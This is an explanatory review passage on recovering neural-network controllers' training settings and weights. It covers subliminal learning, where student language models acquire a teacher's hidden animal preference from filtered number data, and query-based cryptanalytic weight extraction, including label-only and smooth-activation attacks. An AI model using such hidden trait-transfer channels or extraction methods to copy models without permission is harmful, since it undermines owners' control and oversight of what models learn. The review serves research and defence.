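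This kind of inference could help an outsider who wants to reconstruct J but doesn't know the dynamics. It should work less well for controllers trained in varied conditions. The LeLaR network, for instance, was trained with many different moments of inertia, so its behaviour should reveal less about any single set of values.

### Inferring settings and watching a network learn

Researchers can also infer some training settings from a finished network. Chen and colleagues cite two studies of ordinary supervised networks. Oh and colleagues inferred the number of layers, activation function and optimiser, while Wang and Gong inferred hyperparameters used in training.

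A small example shows how a hyperparameter can be recoverable. Suppose training minimises

(θ − 1)² + λθ²

where the second term penalises large weights and λ is the unknown strength of the penalty. At the minimum, λ = (1 − θ)/θ. If the model's output is θx, a single query at x = 1 reveals θ. If the answer is 0.8, then λ is 0.25. But this only works if training reached the minimum, an assumption that often fails in deep reinforcement learning.

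An observer who can watch the training itself doesn't need that assumption. Jacq and colleagues (2019) and Ramponi and colleagues (2020) studied how to infer a reward from a learner's progress. The one-number system x′ = x + u shows why progress is informative. If the cost is qx² + u² and q is unknown, the total cost of gain k from x = 1 is

C(k) = (q + k²) / (2k − k²)

At k = 0.5, the slope of C is (0.5 − q)/0.5625. Suppose one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the gain from 0.5 to 0.589. The slope must have been about −0.89, so q is 1. If we had instead assumed that a finished controller with gain 0.5 was optimal, we would have inferred that q is 0.5. If the learning rate is also unknown, a second step can provide another equation.

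Watching the training does not remove every ambiguity. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes the reward but leaves the exact gradient of J unchanged. Real updates are also noisy, and an optimiser such as Adam rescales them. Most outsiders never see the training and have only records of the finished controller.

### Subliminal learning

A network's outputs can also carry information about seemingly unrelated traits. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in language models and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal and had it generate data such as number sequences. They then removed anything that mentioned the animal and trained a student model on the rest, and the student acquired the preference.

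Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with a seven-billion-weight language model and a preference for cats. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student did so in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

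A smaller experiment, also devised by Cloud and colleagues, makes the role of the starting weights clearer. A teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, it has a few extra outputs that training ignores. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, and never sees a digit or a label. Its accuracy on real digits in Li and colleagues' version was as follows, where random guessing would score about 10%:

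| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same starting weights, but only the extra outputs' own weights can change | 8.37% |
| Same starting weights, but only the shared hidden layer can change | 73.11% |

The extra outputs contain useful information because they use the same hidden layer as the digit outputs. When the teacher learns digits, that layer changes, and the extra outputs change with it.

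A short calculation shows why the shared start helps. Let d be the small change that one step of training on digits makes to the teacher's weights. An extra output then changes by about g·d, where g is that output's gradient with respect to the weights. A student with the same starting weights sees exactly this difference between its own extra output and the teacher's. To reduce it, gradient descent moves the student's weights by

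η(g·d)g

The dot product of this step with d is η(g·d)², which is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Since d was a step towards classifying digits better, the student's step also tends to improve its classification, or at least does no harm, as long as the steps are small.

The argument fails if the student and teacher start with different weights. Suppose each has two weights and its extra output is their sum. If the teacher moves from (0, 0) to (1, 2), its extra output becomes 3. A student that also starts at (0, 0) increases both weights to match, so it moves in roughly the teacher's direction. A student that starts at (5, 0) has an extra output of 5, so it reduces both weights and moves the opposite way.

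This calculation covers only one, but real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the agreement between the student's updates and the direction that would improve its digit classification. The agreement was weak but positive throughout training, and they found that it helped cause subliminal learning.

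### Whether the starting weights have to match

Later experiments with language models show that a shared start is not necessary, although Cloud and colleagues' results suggested it might be. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many teacher-student pairs from two model families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name its teacher's favourite animal.

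| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |

The effect was usually much weaker between different models, but it was too common to be chance. It even occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Tang and colleagues also found that some published Pythia models had the same starting weights, though they were supposed to have different ones, so they had to retrain two models themselves.

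Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. Students of the same model still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and found that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues found it in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as the student learning one particular shift in its internal activity, but reports that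 a test of this explanation failed for the digit network. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that the effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, but also finds decent evidence of transfer between different base models.

These results suggest that knowing a controller's starting weights would help an outsider copy it. The outsider could start a copy from the same weights and train it on the original's recorded actions. The copy might then move towards the original in ways that also improve its predictions in states the record doesn't cover. This could matter when an owner adapts a public network to a new task, because the outsider can download the same network. However, these experiments did not involve controllers trained by reinforcement learning, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

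A controller also gives a student network few outputs to learn from. In Li and colleagues' digit experiment, the student's accuracy rose sharply as extra outputs increased from one to ten. The pendulum controller has one output and InnoCube's network has three.

An outsider cannot use subliminal learning to work out a controller's unknown starting weights from its actions. Given a short list of candidates, the outsider could train a copy from each and see which best predicts actions kept out of training, but this would work only if the true starting weights were on the list. A successful copy would not prove that its starting weights were the right ones, because some transfer occurs even when the starting weights differ.

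A shared starting point also does not ensure that the student reaches the teacher's weights. The calculation shows only that the student's first step does not go against the teacher's, and a student with 75% accuracy on digits has clearly not become the same network. Li and colleagues also found that random noise worked better than real digit images as input for the student. A passive observer of a controller cannot supply such inputs and must learn from the states that normal operation produces.

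## Recovering weights by choosing the inputs

Copying a controller's actions does not reveal its weights, but an observer who can query the controller and get precise outputs can often recover them, up to symmetry, without knowing the reward or anything about the training run. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020), which started much of this work, treats the network as a mathematical function. Its method works the same way however the weights were produced, so the seed, optimiser and stopping rule no longer matter.

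The idea comes from codebreaking. Cryptanalysts judge a cipher partly by asking whether someone who can encrypt messages of their choice could work out the secret key. Ciphers are designed to withstand this attack, but neural networks, whose weights correspond to the key, are not.

### One unit and its kink

A single ReLU unit with one input x contributes

v × max(0, wx + b)

to the network's output. Its graph is flat on one side and sloped on the other, with a kink where wx + b = 0, which is at x = −b/w. From left to right, the slope changes there by v|w|. With v = 3, w = 2 and b = −1, the kink is at 0.5 and the slope changes by 6. An observer can find both numbers by measuring the straight line on each side and calculating where the two lines cross.

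Rescaling the unit changes neither number, so its scale stays unknown, but any choice of scale gives the right function.

The sign of w is a more serious problem. In a network with many units, the others add their own slopes, so the observer can't tell which side of the kink is flat. The units 3 max(0, 2x − 1) and 3 max(0, −2x + 1) have the same kink and differ only by the straight line 6x − 3, which other units might supply. A wrong guess about the sign spoils the recovery of the next layer.

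With several inputs, the kink becomes a crease, and crossing it along each input in turn reveals the relative size of that input's weight. Suppose the slope changes by 6, 3, 0 and 1.5 along the cart controller's four inputs. The sizes of the unit's weights are then in the ratio 4 : 2 : 0 : 1. Moving two inputs together shows whether their weights have the same sign, because their effects add if the signs match and partly cancel if they differ.

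A network with one hidden layer is a sum of such units plus a constant. Once the observer has found every crease and determined the signs, they can calculate the output weights by solving linear equations.

In *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) prove that their method can approximate any ReLU network with one hidden layer in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size and the other quantities involved. The method guarantees only a low average error on normally distributed inputs, not recovery of the original weights. In *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, Daniely and Granot (2021) prove that networks with one hidden layer can be recovered exactly under mild conditions. They extend this result to many networks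 with two hidden layers, including most of those whose first hidden layer has fewer units than the network has inputs and fewer than the second hidden layer has. The cart controller has 4 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, so it is not in that group.

### Why depth makes it harder

An observer can choose the network's inputs but can't directly set the inputs to its second layer, which come from the first. When a first-layer unit is off, its outgoing weights have no effect. About half the units are off at a typical input, so one kink reveals only some of a second-layer unit's weights. The observer has to combine results from several kinks of the same unit, without knowing in advance which unit or layer each kink belongs to.

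Errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights became about 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. They therefore refined each layer before recovering the next.

Recovering the signs took the most computation. If no layer is wider than the one before, an observer can often find an input that changes only one hidden unit and see whether the output responds. For layers that widen, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs. A layer of 64 units has 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and each extra unit doubles the number.

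### From three hidden layers to eight

Carlini and colleagues recovered these networks, among others. The first column gives the number of inputs, the units in each hidden layer and the number of outputs. The weight counts exclude biases.

| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
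| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The paper lists 420 weights for the last network, but that network's layer sizes imply 620. Recovering the largest network's weights took less than an hour. The observer had to know the architecture and be able to submit any input and receive the complete output. The networks used ReLU units and 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits.

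Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, found ways to recover the signs without trying every combination. One method slightly changes the input in the direction that most affects a particular unit. The change tends to reach the output if the unit is on, but the ReLU blocks it if the unit is off. They demonstrated sign recovery on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights.

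That experiment assumed the observer already knew every weight apart from the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the 2020 method could not have supplied those weights, because in practice it had never got past the third hidden layer. On a network with eight layers of 16 units, an earlier team spent more than 36 hours on the fourth layer and recovered only six of its units.

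Liu and colleagues identified two causes. The first is that an early layer can act as a bottleneck. If only two of its units are on, everything after it depends on two numbers, so nudging the input reveals at most two independent facts about a later unit, however many weights that unit has. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of kinks gave a unique answer, but Liu and colleagues could use at least 90% by combining the incomplete answers from pairs of kinks. The second cause is that kinks from deeper layers can look as if they belong to the layer under attack, so the new method filters them out.

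The result, presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026, was the first polynomial-time method to recover deep networks from start to finish. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and eight hidden layers of 8 units, it took under two hours and about 300 million queries. It recovered 99.7% of the weights that can affect the output, but on about a quarter of inputs, at least one missing weight affected the result. The two figures differ because about 93% of the network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In some deeper layers, the method missed up to 15% of the weights. With 16 units per layer, the attack failed at the seventh hidden layer.

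More queries would not find all the missing weights. Suppose unit B receives a signal from unit A, but A is off at every kink of B. The weight between them cannot be measured at any of those kinks, even if both units are on together elsewhere. Liu and colleagues call such weights unreachable. One network had eight of them, and doubling the number of kinks left all eight missing.

Unlike these classifiers, many controllers have few inputs and wide layers. At a typical input to the cart controller, about 32 of the 64 first-layer units are on. A second-layer unit has a weight for each of those 32 units, but nudging the controller's four inputs gives at most four independent equations for these weights. By Liu and colleagues' rule for combining pairs, a kink would be usable only if six or fewer first-layer units were on. An observer could instead follow one unit's crease through many regions,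 since each point on it gives another equation, but the published tests do not include networks with so few inputs and such wide layers. InnoCube's network, with 39 inputs and layers of 64, is closer to the networks that researchers have recovered.

### When only the chosen action is visible

A controller with discrete actions usually shows only its choice, not the scores behind it. Security researchers call this the hard-label setting, after classifiers that return a label such as "cat" without any probabilities. The choices still contain information about the weights. Suppose a controller with two inputs pushes right whenever

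x₂ + 3 max(0, 2x₁ − 1) > 0

and left otherwise. The boundary between the two actions is flat until x₁ reaches 0.5, then falls with a slope of −6. The bend is at the unit's kink, and its size gives the same product of weights as before. The overall scale of the scores remains unknown, because doubling them all never changes a choice.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2025), Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues presented a method based on such bends. They argued that the work it requires grows only polynomially with the number of units and layers. In their test on an image classifier, the method got every sign right, but they gave the code the necessary points on the boundary instead of having it find them through queries.

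In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute the polynomial claim. The method has to find a point on the boundary where each unit switches on or off. In trained networks, they found units that almost never switch, and the number of queries needed to find such a point for one of these units grew exponentially with depth. A unit that is always off can be left out harmlessly, but one that is always on passes its signal to the next layer, so leaving it out introduces errors that stop the attack.

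Their remedy is to infer such a unit's effect from kinks in the next layer. The recovered network then gives the same outputs as the original while the unit stays on. An observer can use it to predict actions almost as well, but may not learn the unit's own weights. The original claim therefore holds only for networks whose units switch often enough, and an observer can't know in advance whether they do.

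Three papers from August and September 2026 addressed other weaknesses:

- The 2025 method has to work out which bends belong to the same unit, and its authors had left the running time of this step out of their tests. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, cut the time for 2,000 points from about 847 hours to about a minute. Using labels alone, they recovered the unsigned weights of the first two layers of a digit classifier and 26 of the 64 units in the third. The second layer alone took about 1.8 billion queries.
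- Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Normal Alignment*, found that the 2025 method for recovering signs did little better than chance in deep layers, where only about 53% of its individual votes were right. Votes in their own method were right about 70% of the time. Combined with a system of equations, it recovered all 512 signs in one network and all 320 in another, but these tests assumed that the observer already knew the earlier layers.
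- Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack on trained deep networks using labels alone, apparently for the first time. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and each copy chose the same label as the original on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

Label-only recovery therefore works on small trained networks. The last result is the most relevant to a controller with discrete actions, because no stage relied on access to the network's internals.

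### Smooth units and controllers with memory

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues thought ReLU units were the one assumption they could not relax, because smooth units have no kink. This limit would have protected the many PPO controllers that use tanh units. But in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) recover weights from networks whose units bend only in a narrow zone and are nearly straight on either side. They look at how the slope changes, and can also identify the type of unit if the observer doesn't know it.

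Their method covers the S-shaped sigmoid function σ. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, every tanh network is also a sigmoid network with different weights and biases, so the official PPO code's choice of tanh does not protect against the method in principle. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also covers recovering networks that use HardTanh, a version of tanh made of three straight pieces, from either full outputs or labels.

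In *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) extend the attack to networks with memory, specifically recurrent networks with ReLU units. With chosen input sequences, a recurrent network behaves like a feedforward network whose depth depends on the number of recurrent layers, not on the length of the sequence. They recovered networks with up to three recurrent layers in both the full-output and label-only settings.

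### Whether a deployed controller meets the conditions

Someone who has the controller's software on a test bench can meet most of the conditions, even if the weights are encrypted. This could be an auditor, or an accident investigator with a sealed copy from the manufacturer. The program will accept any numbers in place of sensor readings, and it can process thousands of queries per second.

Choosing the inputs is much harder for someone who has only the machine. They can set a pendulum's angle by hand, but they can't change cos β without also changing sin β. InnoCube's network also receives the satellite's previous state and the last wheel command, which an operator cannot set independently of the current state. At InnoCube's rate of one command per second, 140,000 queries would take 39 hours and 300 million would take more than nine years.

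Recovering the weights also depends on the range of inputs. Liu and colleagues let every input vary between −1,000 and 1,000, far beyond any real pixel value, so that most units would switch somewhere. The pendulum's velocity stays between −8 and 8, so a unit that computes max(0, velocity + 20) never switches, and the observer cannot separate its weights from those of other units. The observer can still recover the function for every permitted state, which is all that most auditors would need.

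Continuous actions are closest to the full outputs that the attacks require, but the machine may alter them in several ways:

- **Clipping.** If the motor limits torque to 2 newton metres, the observer sees no slopes wherever the network asks for more. The edge of that region still bends where units switch, much like the boundary between two discrete actions, so some information remains.
- **Rounding.** In 16-bit arithmetic, numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart. Nudging the input by 0.00001 where the slope is 6 changes the output by 0.00006, which rounding will usually hide.
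- **Sampling noise.** Suppose the controller adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its actions. To measure a slope of 6 to within 10% from two inputs 0.01 apart, the observer has to average about 560 answers at each. If the inputs are 0.00001 apart, it takes more than 500 million. Wider spacing is cheaper but may take in another unit's kink.
- **Filtering.** Some machines smooth their commands, for example by adding 10% of the network's new output to 90% of the previous command. An observer who holds the input still can wait for the command to settle, but reducing the leftover error to a millionth takes about 130 steps per query.

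Precision may be the hardest condition to meet outside the laboratory. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, and describes them as inapplicable to its own 16-bit image models. Controllers built with PyTorch normally use 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found that rounding outputs to the nearest 2⁻³¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, was enough to make the 2020 attack fail.

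But rounding does not rule out other methods. Attacks have succeeded using only labels, which are far coarser than rounded numbers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) avoids tiny nudges by fitting a network with twice as many units to the observed outputs, then using that network's creases as the starting point for a network of the right size.

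An owner can also make recovery harder during training. *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) trains a network's units to resemble one another, which makes it hard for an attacker to tell which kinks belong to which unit. This is an exception to the rule that training doesn't affect recovery, but it may not last. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that accounts for the similarity and gets past the defence.

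As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of any of these methods on a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Sajid and colleagues tried to recover such a controller's weights, but they used the reward and recorded actions and did not choose any inputs. The two published pendulum controllers would make a good first test because anyone can download them and compare the recovered weights with the real ones.
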